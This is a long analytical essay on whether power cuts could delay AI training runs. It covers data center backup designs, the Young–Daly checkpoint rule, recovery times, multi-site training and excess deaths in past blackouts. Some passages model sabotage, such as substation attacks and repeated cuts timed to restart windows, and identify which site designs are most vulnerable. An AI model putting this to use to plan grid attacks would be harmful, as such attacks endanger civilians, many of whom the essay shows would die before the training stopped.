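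A much larger event followed on 22 July 2026. A mechanical failure took another Virginia line out of service, and about 3,800 megawatts of data center load switched to backup. PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 states, calls it the largest such event in its history. The first 2,970 megawatts switched when the line failed. The loss of demand then raised the voltage, which caused a second group of data centers to switch to backup. Operators reduced the output of power plants and brought the system back within its limits in nine minutes.

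These events suggest that backup systems usually start when they should. Savalia describes the 2026 transfer as thousands of small successes inside the data centers, even though it was a problem for the grid. The events also suggest that a disturbance meant for one data center could affect many others. If thousands of megawatts of demand left a grid already under strain, other customers might lose power. Donnellan and colleagues say there have already been near misses that could have become major grid outages.

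Regulators now want data centers to stay connected to the grid through brief disturbances. Texas rules requiring this took effect on 1 August 2026, and PJM expects nationwide requirements in 2027. The rules may prevent some needless switches to backup power, but a data center will still need its generators when the grid goes down.

### AI chips without backup power

Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta is an exception to the usual design. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) says the company chose a location with resilient grid power and could therefore omit on-site generation, UPS systems and duplicate power connections for its graphics processors. This saved money and let the site open sooner. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* estimates that the computers can draw 636 megawatts and that the site probably trains models for OpenAI. Backing up that load would take more than 200 diesel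 generators of 3 megawatts each.

The company says the site can achieve "4×9 availability at 3×9 cost". Four nines means the site has power 99.99 percent of the time, or all but about 53 minutes in an average year. Three nines would mean almost nine hours without power. These are averages for ordinary faults and are a poor guide to the risk of sabotage. A six-hour blackout, like the longest one in Ukraine in 2015, would equal nearly seven years of outages at 53 minutes a year.

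For the chips at such a site, *B* is close to zero. They would stop as soon as the grid failed, with no time to save a checkpoint. But Microsoft was describing only the graphics processors and may have kept backup power for storage and networking. If so, earlier checkpoints would be safe and training could resume soon after the power returned.

It's unclear how many AI companies will follow this example. Donnellan and colleagues report that some large training sites were built quickly using designs borrowed from cryptocurrency mines, which have little backup power. More recently, they have seen a trend toward greater resilience, with more sites where staff can maintain any part of the power system without a shutdown. Companies would have another reason to install generators if they thought a foreign government might cut their power.

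### Power plants at the data center

Some AI data centers have their own power plants, often gas turbines or engines, and may use the grid only as a supplement or reserve. When the grid fails, such a data center can continue normally if its plant can disconnect from the grid and match the site's demand on its own.

Matching that demand is difficult because the chips in a training run start and stop working at the same time. In *AI’s volatile power demand is damaging its own data centers*, Malik (2026) quotes an energy executive who says half the demand of a gigawatt site can appear and disappear every few seconds. Power experts told her that cranks had broken off small gas engines at data centers. One unnamed person said turbines had cracked at xAI's Colossus site in Memphis, where batteries were later added to smooth the load. Elsewhere, such batteries have sometimes needed replacing within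 months or even weeks.

Several of the people Malik quotes sell equipment that would help with the problem, so they have a reason to emphasize it. But almost all of the more than three dozen experts she spoke to said the physical strain was evident. Someone involved in financing data centers told her that some were running closer to 80 percent of the time, when investors had assumed they would run almost continuously. If such a site is completely down for the other fifth of the year, it loses 73 days to its own faults, compared with about four days for the longer of the two Berlin blackouts.

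Frequent breakdowns could also hide an attack. An operator who is used to turbines cracking might mistake sabotage for wear, much as the owner of the smaller Polish heat and power plant at first blamed its contractors.

A gas-fired data center also needs a steady supply of gas, which usually arrives by pipeline, with little or no reserve on site. Gas and electricity networks can fail together. During the Texas freeze of February 2021, cold weather cut gas production, and power cuts to gas facilities then made the shortage worse. A company can reduce this risk with a second pipeline or stored fuel, at extra cost. Malik reports that Microsoft requires 99.999 percent reliability, or about five minutes of downtime a year, from a 2.67-gigawatt campus planned in West Texas. The developer allowed extra time for engineering to meet that standard, so power delivery will begin in 2028 instead of 2027.

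The three designs respond to a grid failure as follows.

| Design | Immediate effect | How long it can run without the grid (*B*) | What could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full backup | Computers keep running on batteries, then on diesel | Typically 24 to 48 hours, longer with deliveries | A failed UPS, switch or generator, or a lack of fuel |
| No backup for the AI chips | Chips stop; storage and networking may continue | Close to zero for the chips | The grid failure itself |
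| On-site power plant | Little or none, if the plant can run independently | As long as the fuel arrives and the machines work | A gas shortage, a breakdown or an attack on the plant |

A 100-hour blackout like the one in Berlin would stop the chips without backup power throughout. A site with full backup would lose two to three days of computing if it had typical fuel reserves and received no deliveries. A site with a working on-site power plant could keep running.

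### Who can switch off a single data center

The easiest way to cut power to one data center is through its utility. If the site has its own substation, the utility's operators can open the substation's breakers from their control room without affecting other customers. Grid operators already disconnect some customers when electricity runs short, because the whole grid might otherwise collapse.

Some large customers agree in advance to use less power when the grid operator asks. Savalia writes in Power Magazine that federal regulators have told six grid operators to justify or reform how they connect large customers, including the options for those willing to cut back. He says agreeing to cut back is now the fastest way for a data center to get power.

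Data centers are good candidates for such cuts because their backup generators let them keep computing while the grid supplies everyone else. In the summer of 2026, PJM got permission from the US Department of Energy to call on standby generators during a heat wave. It was the third time that year, according to kilovar1959 (2026), in *The Record We Won’t Know for Sixty Days*, a newsletter about the power grid. So during a shortage, an American data center might have to disconnect from the grid before households do, unless the government gives it priority.

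A government could use the same breakers to stop a training run on its own territory, for instance to comply with a treaty. The rules for managing shortages probably wouldn't authorize this, so the government would need another legal basis. It would also have to keep the company from switching to its own generators, perhaps by stopping fuel deliveries or sending inspectors. For a site with a gas plant, it could order the pipeline company to close a valve.

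A foreign government can't give those orders. It could ask the host government to cut the power, and if the host agreed, it wouldn't need to launch a cyberattack or damage a substation. If the host refused, its utility would try to restore whatever the attacker had switched off, and its police or army could escort the fuel trucks.

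## How much a power cut sets back a training run

A six-hour blackout, about as long as the worst of the 2015 outages in Ukraine, would probably delay a three-month AI training run by less than a day, even at a data center without backup power. Large training runs stop every few hours anyway, because chips and cables fail, so AI companies have become good at resuming them from a saved copy.

Much of the delay from a short blackout comes after power returns. Staff have to restart the cooling, the network and thousands of computers, so a cluster that loses power for an hour might need half a day to resume training.

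### What a checkpoint contains

Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, over many thousands of steps. In each step, the chips process a batch of data, work out how the parameters should change, exchange their results and apply the changes. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes very large runs at Meta in which a step takes about 20 seconds on average.

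The chips hold the state of a training run in memory that goes blank when the power fails, so the operator needs a checkpoint to resume. The checkpoint has to include both the model and a record of how each parameter has been changing, which the training software uses to decide the next change. *TierCheck* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) puts the total at 14 bytes per parameter, of which only two are the working copy of the model. A checkpoint of a model with a trillion parameters therefore takes up 14 terabytes, which would fit on one large hard drive.

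### How often to save

An operator who saves constantly wastes time on saving, and one who saves rarely has to repeat a lot of work after a failure. J. W. Young published a rule for the best compromise in 1974. Saxena, Hukerikar and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function*, give a short derivation. Let *M* be the average time between failures, *S* the time for which each save holds up the training, and *I* the interval between saves. The operator saves *M / I* times before the next failure, and the failure destroys half an interval of work on average. The time lost per failure is then

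*M × S / I + I / 2*

plus the time needed to recover, which doesn't depend on *I*. The first term shrinks as the interval grows and the second term grows with it. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives

*I = √(2 × S × M)*

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training Meta's Llama 3 language model. That is one every 3.1 hours, or 11,135 seconds, which is a realistic value for *M*. If each save pauses the chips for 30 seconds, the best interval between saves is √(2 × 30 × 11,135) ≈ 817 seconds, or about 14 minutes, and a failure destroys about seven minutes of work on average. The 30-second pause is an assumption, and modern systems often pause for less time because they copy most of the data in the background.

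J. T. Daly later refined the rule to account for the time a system spends down and recovering, so engineers often call it the Young–Daly rule. *Optimal Checkpointing Period* (2013) gives both versions. In this example, ten minutes of downtime and recovery would lengthen the best interval by only about 20 seconds.

Chips fail so often that their failures almost entirely determine how often an operator saves. One blackout would have raised the number of unexpected interruptions in Meta's run from 419 to 420. An operator who saves every 14 minutes because of faulty chips would therefore lose little work in a blackout, even without having planned for one.

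Operators may save less often than in this example. Salpekar and colleagues write a checkpoint to permanent storage every 100 steps, or about every 33 minutes at 20 seconds a step. A sudden power cut would then destroy about 17 minutes of work on average.

### Training runs that stop several times an hour

Meta trained Llama 3 on about 16,000 graphics processors (GPUs) and, despite the interruptions, kept training productively more than 90 percent of the time. It traced about 78 percent of the unexpected interruptions to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. Automatic systems handled nearly all of the interruptions, and engineers had to do significant manual work only three times in the 54 days.

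ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, has since done better. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that a three-month run on 9,600 GPUs spent up to 97 percent of its time training. The other 3 percent would be about 65 hours in a 90-day run.

Hardware failures interrupt larger training runs more often. Google trained Gemini 2.5 on groups of 8,960 chips in several data centers, and failures interrupted the run several times an hour. Without its newer software, Google would have had to wait ten minutes or more for replacement machines after each failure. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports that with the software, training continues on the remaining chips after a pause of tens of seconds, at about 97 percent of its normal speed. The chips were computing for 93.4 percent of the run. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood*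 (2026) gives a similar measure of 97 percent for the first Gemini model, which Google trained at a smaller scale.

About 4.5 percent of the steps in the Gemini 2.5 run were replays or returns to an earlier state, because engineers were debugging the model. In a 90-day run, that would be about 91 hours of repeated computing, on top of 143 hours in which the chips weren't computing.

Recovery becomes harder at around 100,000 GPUs. Salpekar and colleagues expect a failure every 18 minutes at that size, and restarting the whole job takes up to ten minutes, which leaves only 44 percent of the time for training. They propose dividing the cluster into 10 to 20 groups, each with a full copy of the model, so that the others can continue while one restarts. They estimate this raises productive time to 80 percent. Lee, Chen and colleagues (2026) also find in *SPARe* that restarts can take up most of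 the training time above 100,000 GPUs unless engineers change the method.

AI companies therefore already lose more time to ordinary faults than they would to a short blackout. But their recovery systems may work less well in a blackout, because engineers designed them to handle a few failed machines in a cluster that still has power.

### When every machine fails at once

Han and colleagues distinguish failures by which copies of the training state survive. After a software crash, a machine still has the latest state in its own memory. If the machine itself breaks, a copy in a neighboring machine's memory survives. If a whole rack of machines loses power, both copies disappear and the operator has to restore the state from remote storage, which is much slower. Han and colleagues put the neighbor's copy in the same rack because this makes frequent saving faster and they consider rack failures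 rare enough to accept the risk.

ByteDance also plans for small failures. Its system copies the training state to other machines and keeps a few spare machines ready to take over. For a job on 1,024 machines, four spares should be enough 99 percent of the time. Wan and colleagues justify this by observing that simultaneous failures of several machines are "extremely rare". An attacker who cuts a site's power causes that kind of failure, and four spares are of little use if 50 machines don't restart.

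A blackout is still unlikely to destroy a training run. ByteDance also saves to disks in the machines, which keep their data without electricity, and Meta keeps permanent checkpoints in case the whole system has to restart. The risk is greater for a company that relies only on copies in memory. Google's engineers used spare copies in memory to recover from hardware failures while training Gemini Ultra, according to *Gemini* (2023). A blackout at one site would erase every copy there, but Google had spread the run over several data centers.

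Operators sometimes have to go back further than the latest checkpoint. *K2-Horizon* (2026) reports that engineers once went back 4,217 steps during the main training of a 375-billion-parameter open-source model. At Meta's 20 seconds a step, that would be more than 23 hours of work, although the steps in this run may have been shorter or longer. In a later phase of the same run, engineers needed only the latest checkpoint after 30 of 33 interruptions. So 15 minutes of lost work is a reasonable assumption for a blackout, but the loss could reach a day if a checkpoint is damaged.

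### Getting a dark cluster running again

Restarting the training software on machines that still have power takes minutes. ByteDance needed about 13 minutes to stop and restart a whole job on more than 16,000 GPUs. After a blackout, staff first have to restore the cooling, storage and network, then start the machines and find the ones that no longer work.

There are few public figures on how much a power cut sets back an AI cluster, but some exist for scientific supercomputers. In October 2019, a California utility twice cut power to Cori, then the world's thirteenth most powerful supercomputer, when it switched off part of its grid to prevent wildfires. The staff had about five hours' warning the first time and needed two to three hours to shut Cori down. After the power returned, they needed six to eight hours to get everything running, according to the data center magazine DCD. They lost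 no data. The site's generators could power the network and some of the storage but not Cori, which used 3.9 megawatts.

Unplanned outages at other research clusters had more varied results. The quickest recovery was in December 2023, after a dip in grid voltage tripped a circuit breaker at a shared university computing center in Massachusetts. Boston University's cluster there was running again an hour after power returned to its racks, according to the university's *Resolved* (2023). A similar dip on 19 April 2026 caused an outage that staff noticed at 2:18 a.m. and had resolved by 6 a.m., according to Boston University's *RESOLVED* (2026).

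Other clusters took longer to recover. After a cooling failure at the same Massachusetts center, Harvard's computers lost power for more than four and a half hours. Most then returned to service, but staff expected the rest to take several days, according to FAS Research Computing's *Power Loss at MGHPCC*. At the University of California, Davis, a breaker tripped on 26 August 2026. Power returned that evening, but staff left the machines off until the next day, according to HPC at UCD's *Hive* (2026).

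A sudden loss of power can also break hardware, which is partly why Cori's managers shut it down in advance. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, where Cori stood, reported at least one major hardware failure after an unplanned outage at its main data center one April. Some storage stayed offline for an extra day while staff waited for a replacement.

These examples suggest that recovery could take anywhere from an hour to several days. Twelve hours is a plausible middle value for an AI cluster, somewhat longer than Cori needed. A 100-megawatt cluster uses about 25 times as much power as Cori did and has more parts that can fail, but its owner has more staff and a much stronger financial reason to hurry. Training could also resume before every machine works. If 5 percent of the machines stayed off for three days and the rest trained at normal speed, the run would lose less than four additional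 hours.

### What a blackout costs a 90-day run

For an outage of length *T* that outlasts the backup power (*B*), the delay is still

*D = (T − B) + L + R*

A 90-day run has 2,160 hours. Suppose the restart (*R*) takes 12 hours and a sudden stop destroys 15 minutes of work (*L*).

At a site without backup power, a 75-minute outage, about as long as the one near Kyiv in 2016, delays the run by 1.25 + 0.25 + 12 = 13.5 hours, or 0.6 percent of its length. A six-hour outage delays it by 18.25 hours, or 0.8 percent. The longer outage lasts almost five times as long but causes only about a third more delay, because the restart takes up most of the time in both cases.

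At a site with fuel for 48 hours, neither outage delays the run. A 72-hour outage delays it by 36 hours, or 1.7 percent. *L* is zero here because the operator has time to save before the fuel runs out. If an orderly shutdown takes two or three hours, as it did for Cori, the operator has to stop training that much earlier, and the delay rises to as much as 39 hours.

The restart time is the least certain number here. The delays below assume it takes either one hour, as it did for Boston University's cluster in 2023, or three days.

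| Outage and backup | Restart of 1 hour | Restart of 12 hours | Restart of 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 minutes, no backup | 2.5 hours (0.1%) | 13.5 hours (0.6%) | 73.5 hours (3.4%) |
| 6 hours, no backup | 7.25 hours (0.3%) | 18.25 hours (0.8%) | 78.25 hours (3.6%) |
| 72 hours, no backup | 73.25 hours (3.4%) | 84.25 hours (3.9%) | 144.25 hours (6.7%) |
| 6 hours, 48 hours of fuel | None | None | None |
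| 72 hours, 48 hours of fuel | 25 hours (1.2%) | 36 hours (1.7%) | 96 hours (4.4%) |

The worst case in the table delays the run by only six days. With a 12-hour restart, the six-hour blackout without backup delays the run by less than a third of the 65 hours that ByteDance's run would lose to ordinary faults over 90 days. Delaney's threshold of six months (4,320 hours) is about 237 times the delay from that blackout.

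### Repeated cuts

At a data center without backup power, an attacker could exploit the time a cluster takes to restart. A cut of a few minutes would stop the chips and delay training by about 12 hours. If the attacker cut the power again each time the cluster finished restarting, training would make no progress. Six-hour cuts would have to come every 18 hours, so a six-month delay would take 240 of them. That is a third of the 720 needed if restarts took no time, but still far more than hackers are known to have managed anywhere.

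Less frequent cuts would only slow the run. With a six-hour cut every week, the run would lose 18.25 of each week's 168 hours, so 90 days of training would take about 101. To cause that delay, the attacker would have to succeed 14 times, and the company would probably respond long before the fourteenth cut. Batteries that last a few minutes would make very short cuts harmless, and rented generators would help against longer ones.

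Fuel reserves also make it harder to stop a site with repeated power cuts. A site with 48 hours of diesel can run through eight six-hour cuts before its tanks are empty, so the attacker would have to use up the diesel faster than the operator could replace it.

### Training in several places

So far, the calculation has assumed that all the chips are at one site. If a run uses several sites and the others can continue without the one that loses power, the delay is roughly

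*D = s × (T − B + R)*

where *s* is the share of the chips at the dark site. With four equal sites and no backup power, a six-hour outage at one of them costs 0.25 × 18 = 4.5 hours. If one dominant site has 80 percent of the chips, the same outage there costs 14.4 hours, not much less than if it had all of them.

Whether the other sites can continue depends on the training method. In the simplest method, every chip has to finish its part before any can start the next step, so losing one site stops them all. An attacker could then target the site with the weakest power supply, so spreading the run across sites would make it easier to stop. If the sites that still had power held a copy of a checkpoint, the operator could restart the run there at a lower speed.

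Newer methods avoid most of this interruption. In Meta's system, each group of several thousand GPUs sits within one building and has a full copy of the model, so if one building loses power, the groups in other buildings can keep training. Salpekar and colleagues measured a three-minute pause after a failure in a cluster of about 98,000 GPUs. Google's system for Gemini 2.5 also automatically reduces the number of chips it uses after a failure.

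It is less clear that these systems would cope with the loss of a whole site. Meta's method restarts one group at a time, and Google's 97 percent figure is for localized failures. Rare failures of the automatic adjustment accounted for about half of the time that Google's chips weren't computing. A run that continues with far fewer chips also processes less data in each step, which could affect the model's quality. Salpekar and colleagues found no significant effect from their recovery method, but they tested this on 256 GPUs and extrapolated to larger clusters.

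The buildings in Meta's design are close together because the groups exchange large amounts of data, so a regional blackout could reach all of them. Spreading a run across data centers in four regions would give better protection, because an attacker would have to black out all four at the same time to stop it.

### Moving the run elsewhere

If a site has no power for weeks, the company can try to continue the run on other chips. The astronomer Peter Nugent and his team did something similar on a smaller scale during the California shutoffs. They were using Cori to search for the faint light from collisions of neutron stars and black holes, which fades within about a day. They had already adapted their software to run on another cluster at the laboratory, but that cluster was going to lose power too. The team had enough warning to copy its data to Amazon's cloud service and kept working there.

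The main difficulty in moving an AI training run to another site is finding tens of thousands of suitable chips. Copying the run is much easier. A 14-terabyte checkpoint would take about 19 minutes to send over a 100-gigabit-per-second connection, and a careful company would already have a copy at another site. To get the chips, the company could rent them, or use the ones that run its finished models for customers and accept the lost revenue. A government that considered the project vital could order other companies to make room for it.

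Suppose an attacker destroys a data center's substation on the first day of a 90-day run and the site stays dark for 180 days. The company needs 14 days to move the run to other chips, which are half as fast. By the time the site has power again, the run has completed 83 days' worth of work, and it finishes a week later if the company moves it back without losing time. The delay is 97 days, compared with 180 if the company had waited for power. If the attack comes halfway through, with 45 days of work left, the run finishes on the slower chips and the delay is 59 days. If the replacement chips are as fast as the originals, the delay is 14 days in both cases.

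A long blackout would hurt a company most if it had most of its chips at one site and couldn't rent or borrow enough elsewhere, because it would have to wait for the power to come back. To count on this, an attacker would have to know that the company had no alternative, and a company that expected an attack could reserve some chips in advance.

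## What a blackout does to civilians

In August 2003, a blackout left most of New York City without power for about a day, and roughly 90 more people died than researchers would have expected. A data center with 48 hours of diesel could have kept running, so an attacker who wanted to stop it by blacking out the region would have had to keep the power off for about twice as long.

Health officials usually count the deaths that a doctor or coroner connects to a blackout. They miss many, because a death certificate may give a heart attack as the cause without mentioning that an oxygen machine had stopped. Statisticians instead estimate excess deaths, which are the number of deaths that occurred minus the number expected without the blackout. These estimates include indirect deaths, but they don't identify the victims and have wide margins of error.

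### Outages of a few hours

The published investigations of the Ukrainian blackouts of 2015 and 2016 record no deaths or injuries. This is weak evidence that the blackouts were harmless, because nobody seems to have checked the death rates, and a check would probably have missed a small increase. Suppose the 225,000 customers who lost power in 2015 represented half a million people. At Ukraine's death rate of roughly 15 per thousand a year, about 60 of them would have died in any three days. A 5 percent increase would have meant three more deaths, which is well within the normal variation of about eight.

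The Iberian blackout of April 2025 lasted about ten hours and affected enough people to test whether deaths rose. In *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout*, Konstantinoudis and Riou (2026) used daily deaths from 2010 to 2024 to predict how many people would have died without the blackout, allowing for temperature, holidays and COVID-19. They estimate that Spain had 167 more deaths than expected on the day of the blackout and the next two days, with a plausible range of 28 to 300. Spanish officials had confirmed seven deaths. Women aged 85 and over accounted for most of the increase.

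The estimate is uncertain. An earlier analysis by García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues (2025), *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage*, estimated 147 excess deaths, but its range of −35 to 330 was compatible with no effect. Konstantinoudis and Riou found no clear increase in Portugal, and none in Spain over the whole week. Some of the victims may have been so frail that they would have died a few days later anyway.

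The percentage increase in deaths is also uncertain. Konstantinoudis and Riou put it at 2.4 percent, but about 1,200 people die in Spain on an ordinary day, so 167 extra deaths over three days would be an increase of nearly 5 percent. García-García and colleagues estimate slightly fewer extra deaths and an increase of 4.2 percent, which is closer to 5 percent than to 2.4.

### One day in New York

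The evidence for the 2003 blackout is stronger. In *Lights out*, Anderson and Bell (2012) compared deaths in New York on 14 and 15 August with the number expected from daily records for 1987 to 2005, adjusted for weather, season and day of the week. Accidental deaths rose by 122 percent (range 28 to 287) and deaths from disease by 25 percent (range 12 to 41). The death rate stayed slightly elevated for the rest of August, so the blackout had not simply brought deaths forward by a few days.

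The city's health department had attributed only six deaths to the blackout, most of them from carbon monoxide poisoning, according to Fox News. Of the 90 excess deaths, 12 were accidents and 38 were from heart and circulatory conditions. Ambulances were slower, most pharmacies were closed, and firefighters rescued hundreds of people from elevators. The day was also very warm. The statistical model adjusts for the usual effect of heat, but heat does more harm to people without fans or air conditioning, and the blackout caused that extra harm.

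Smaller blackouts can kill people too. Konstantinoudis and Riou cite research that linked smaller outages in New York between 2002 and 2014 to 2 to 6 percent more deaths over the following one to three days. An attacker who blacked out only a few neighborhoods around a data center might still cause deaths.

### Several days in a Texas winter

In February 2021, a winter storm overwhelmed the Texas grid, and millions of people had no reliable electricity for several days. The state health department's final count was 246 deaths. According to Insurance Journal's *Texas Officials Revise Death Count of 2021 Winter Storm to 246* (2022), 161 people died of hypothermia and other injuries from the cold, 19 of carbon monoxide poisoning, and 25 because an existing illness got worse, for instance when their dialysis or oxygen treatment stopped. But the count covers the whole storm, including 22 deaths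 on dangerous roads that might have happened even if the power had stayed on.

Other estimates are much higher. BuzzFeed News estimated 702 excess deaths in the week ending 20 February, with a range of 426 to 978, according to Austin public radio station KUT (2021). Ariel Karlinsky, a statistician who had advised BuzzFeed, later estimated 814 by separating the excess deaths from those attributed to COVID-19. He called this number "very, very preliminary", according to KUT's *One year later, many question the 'official' number of deaths* (2022).

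*Texas has an official death count from the 2021 blackout* (Weber, 2022) reports the health department's response that its figure was a count and the others were a statistical exercise. That count included only deaths that a medical examiner or coroner had linked to the freeze. The president of a local ambulance workers' association described someone who had died while trying to recharge a breathing machine in a car. She thought the official record would say only "respiratory arrest", so such a count might miss the death.

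Karlinsky's best argument for blaming the blackout is that he found no similar increase in neighboring states, where the weather was also bad but the power stayed on. The comparison is imperfect because homes there may be better insulated and people more used to the cold. The statistical estimates are probably more accurate than the official count, though they can't separate the effects of the blackout from those of the cold that made it dangerous.

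*Winter Storm Uri, Mortality, and Health Care Use of Nursing Home Residents* (Downer, Holland and colleagues, 2025) followed 45,439 long-term residents of 1,174 Texas nursing homes. Weekly death rates rose by 0.13 percentage points more at homes that lost power, water or both than at homes that lost neither. At homes that lost both, the rate rose by 0.60 points more. Homes that lost only power showed no significant difference.

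That last result may understate the harm, because the comparison leaves out the week of the storm and the week after it. In Florida, nursing home residents who lost power after Hurricane Irma were about 25 percent more likely to die within seven days than those who kept it, according to *Association of Power Outage With Mortality and Hospitalizations*. The Texas result does suggest that a blackout is more dangerous when it also stops the water supply.

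| Blackout | Length and weather | Official deaths | Estimated excess deaths | Excess deaths per million residents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spain, 2025 | About 10 hours, mild | 7 | 167 over three days | About 3.5 |
| New York City, 2003 | About a day, very warm | 6 | About 90 | About 11 |
| Texas, 2021 | Several days for many people, freezing | 246 | 702 in one week | About 24 |

Many Texans never lost power, so the rate among those who did was higher than 24 per million. The weather was worse in each successive row, so the table can't show how much of the increase from one row to the next is due to the length of the outage.

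### Weeks and months

Longer blackouts have usually come with a disaster or a war, which makes their effects harder to isolate. After Hurricane Maria destroyed much of Puerto Rico's grid in 2017, the island's government first reported 65 deaths and later accepted an independent estimate of almost 3,000, according to KUT. The estimate works out to about 900 deaths per million residents, but it includes deaths from the hurricane itself.

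When Iraq lost power after the 1991 bombing, pumps at water and sewage works stopped. When the pressure in a water pipe drops, contaminated groundwater can seep in. Without working pumps, untreated sewage may also flow into rivers that supply other towns with drinking water. The resulting diarrhea is most dangerous to small children. Iraqi hospitals had to treat more patients with less electricity and clean water. *Violent conflict and breastfeeding*, a study of infant feeding in Iraq, says the damage to the electricity supply compounded the disruption of health services.

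Researchers disagree widely about how many children died. *Diarrhoea and acute respiratory infections prevalence and risk factors among under-five children* compares two estimates of excess deaths among children under five. Blacker and colleagues estimated 380,000 to 480,000 between 1991 and 1998, while Mason and colleagues estimated no more than 68,000 between 1991 and 1996. The two extra years can't explain a more than fivefold difference. Demographers later challenged the survey data behind the high estimates, so those figures are not a sound basis for judging the bombing's effects.

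Even an accurate total would not show how many children died because the power was off. The United Nations imposed sanctions in August 1990, five months before the bombing, and kept them in place for years afterward. After the war, the government crushed uprisings in the north and south. *Causes and differentials of childhood mortality in Iraq* adds that the economy had been shrinking since about 1980 and that the money available for health care fell by 90 percent during the 1990s. A waterworks might have stood idle because it had no electricity, chlorine, spare parts or staff, and each shortage made the others worse.

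There is even less evidence on adults. *A Novel Method for Verifying War Mortality while Estimating Iraqi Deaths* relies on Iraqis' reports of deaths among their brothers and sisters. Reported deaths more than doubled when the coalition attacked in January 1991, and deaths from war injuries then fell to low levels. But the analysis ends before the effects of the sanctions had accumulated, and most deaths in a blackout are not from injuries. It is fairly clear that the loss of power contributed to deaths in Iraq, but no one can reliably say how many.

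Ukraine's winter of 2025–26 is better documented, though the documentation mostly covers hardship. The UN Human Rights Office's *Attacks against Ukraine's energy infrastructure and update on the human rights situation* (2026) reports that people at times had electricity for only a couple of hours a day, and that many went without heating for weeks while temperatures fell below −20°C. Russia carried out at least 423 attacks on electricity facilities and 74 on heating plants between October 2025 and March 2026, according to the office's *UN report details increase in civilian deaths amid systematic strikes* (2026).

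Several strikes on two heat and power plants in Kyiv each cut off heating to nearly 6,000 multi-story buildings. The authorities eventually announced that more than 1,100 of them would not get central heating back that winter, according to the UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine's *Energy attacks amid an unusually harsh winter are exposing Ukraine's civilians* (2026). Hospitals postponed procedures and schools closed. People who couldn't use stairs were trapped in their homes when the elevators stopped, and some had to move to institutions.

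The UN recorded 1,272 civilians killed in the hostilities between December and May. That count doesn't measure how many people died because they were cold or missed treatment. To estimate those deaths, researchers would have to separate the effects of the blackouts from the war's other effects on health, as in Iraq.

The shortage continued into the autumn of 2026. The Kyiv Independent reported in October that new strikes had left hundreds of thousands of people without power and water, that the Kyiv metro had temporarily lost power after two of the attacks, and that the city still had too little backup generation.

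### How long civilian reserves last

Hospitals are the best prepared. The Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, expects them to plan for 96 hours without outside help. The plan may be to reduce services or evacuate, so a hospital doesn't have to store 96 hours of fuel. Backup power can also fail, as it did during Hurricane Sandy in 2012, when NYU Langone hospital in Manhattan had to evacuate about 300 patients at night.

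A blackout's effect on water supplies varies from city to city. In the 2003 blackout, Cleveland's pumping stations had no backup power, and large parts of the area lost water pressure within hours. New York's reservoirs are high enough to supply lower floors by gravity, but the blackout stopped the pumps that lift drinking water in buildings with more than six floors, according to *Power Outage Preparedness and Concern among Vulnerable New York City Residents*. People on the upper floors could therefore lose water almost as soon as the power went out.

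Many mobile phone masts have only a few hours of battery power. After Hurricane Katrina, the US Federal Communications Commission tried to require eight hours at most of them, but the rule never took effect. California now requires 72 hours in areas with a high risk of wildfire. During part of the 2003 blackout in New York, mobile phones didn't work, so some people couldn't call an ambulance.

People who depend on medical equipment at home often have the least backup power. The NYC Health Department's *How power outages affect health* reports that 7.6 percent of the city's households include someone who uses such equipment, which is more than 240,000 households if the city has about 3.2 million. A battery may run an oxygen machine or a ventilator for a few hours, and many people have no spare.

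| User | Typical reserve without the grid |
|---|---|
| Upper floors of tall buildings | None for elevators; little or none for water |
| Home medical equipment | None to several hours |
| Mobile phone masts | Often a few hours; up to 72 where regulators require it |
| Water works | None without backup power; days with generators and fuel |
| Hospitals | Often several days, if the generators work |
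| Data center with full backup | 24 to 48 hours, longer with deliveries |

### Who runs out first

A regional blackout long enough to exhaust a well-supplied data center's fuel would probably exhaust many civilian reserves first. This is an inference from separate evidence on deaths, reserves and data centers, as no study seems to have tested it directly. It seems likely to hold for people who live on upper floors or use medical equipment at home, and for many phone users. It is less certain for hospitals, which may have more fuel than the data center.

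Suppose an attacker blacks out a region of two million people for 72 hours, delaying a training cluster with 48 hours of fuel by about 36 hours. At New York's rate of 11 deaths per million, about 22 people would die, and probably more because the New York blackout was much shorter. A delay of Delaney's six months would take 120 such blackouts, which would kill more than 2,600 people at the same rate. The rate would change with the weather, the population's age and how well people learned to prepare, but the attacker would have to accept many deaths for a short delay.

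Competition for fuel could make this worse. The diesel that a 100-megawatt cluster burns could supply 50 hospitals that use 2 megawatts each. If the government sends fuel to hospitals first, the data center stops sooner and fewer patients die. If it considers the AI project vital and supplies the data center first, the attack could leave hospitals short of fuel without stopping the training.

The inference fails when the chips have no backup power. A five-minute cut would stop such a cluster for about half a day, while most households would only have to reset their clocks. Even people on home ventilators might get through it on batteries. Repeated very short cuts would therefore do much more damage to the training run, relative to the harm to civilians, than a single long blackout.

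It also fails if the attacker can cut off the data center alone, because the civilian reserves don't matter in that case. A remote site is a weaker exception. It has few neighbors, but the line that supplies it may also supply a small town with one clinic and one water pump, and repair crews may take longer to arrive.

The worst case for civilians is a data center that runs on its own power plant, because a regional blackout would harm them without stopping the project.

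### When a very large load disappears or returns

Even a cut that isolates a single data center can affect other customers. The generators on a grid turn in step, at a speed that sets its frequency (60 hertz in North America). If a large customer suddenly disappears, the generators produce more power than the remaining customers use, and the surplus speeds them up. The frequency at first rises by roughly

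*f × P / (2 × H × G)*

hertz per second, where *f* is the normal frequency, *P* is the lost demand, *G* is the combined capacity of the running generators, and *H* is the number of seconds for which the energy stored in their rotation could supply that capacity.

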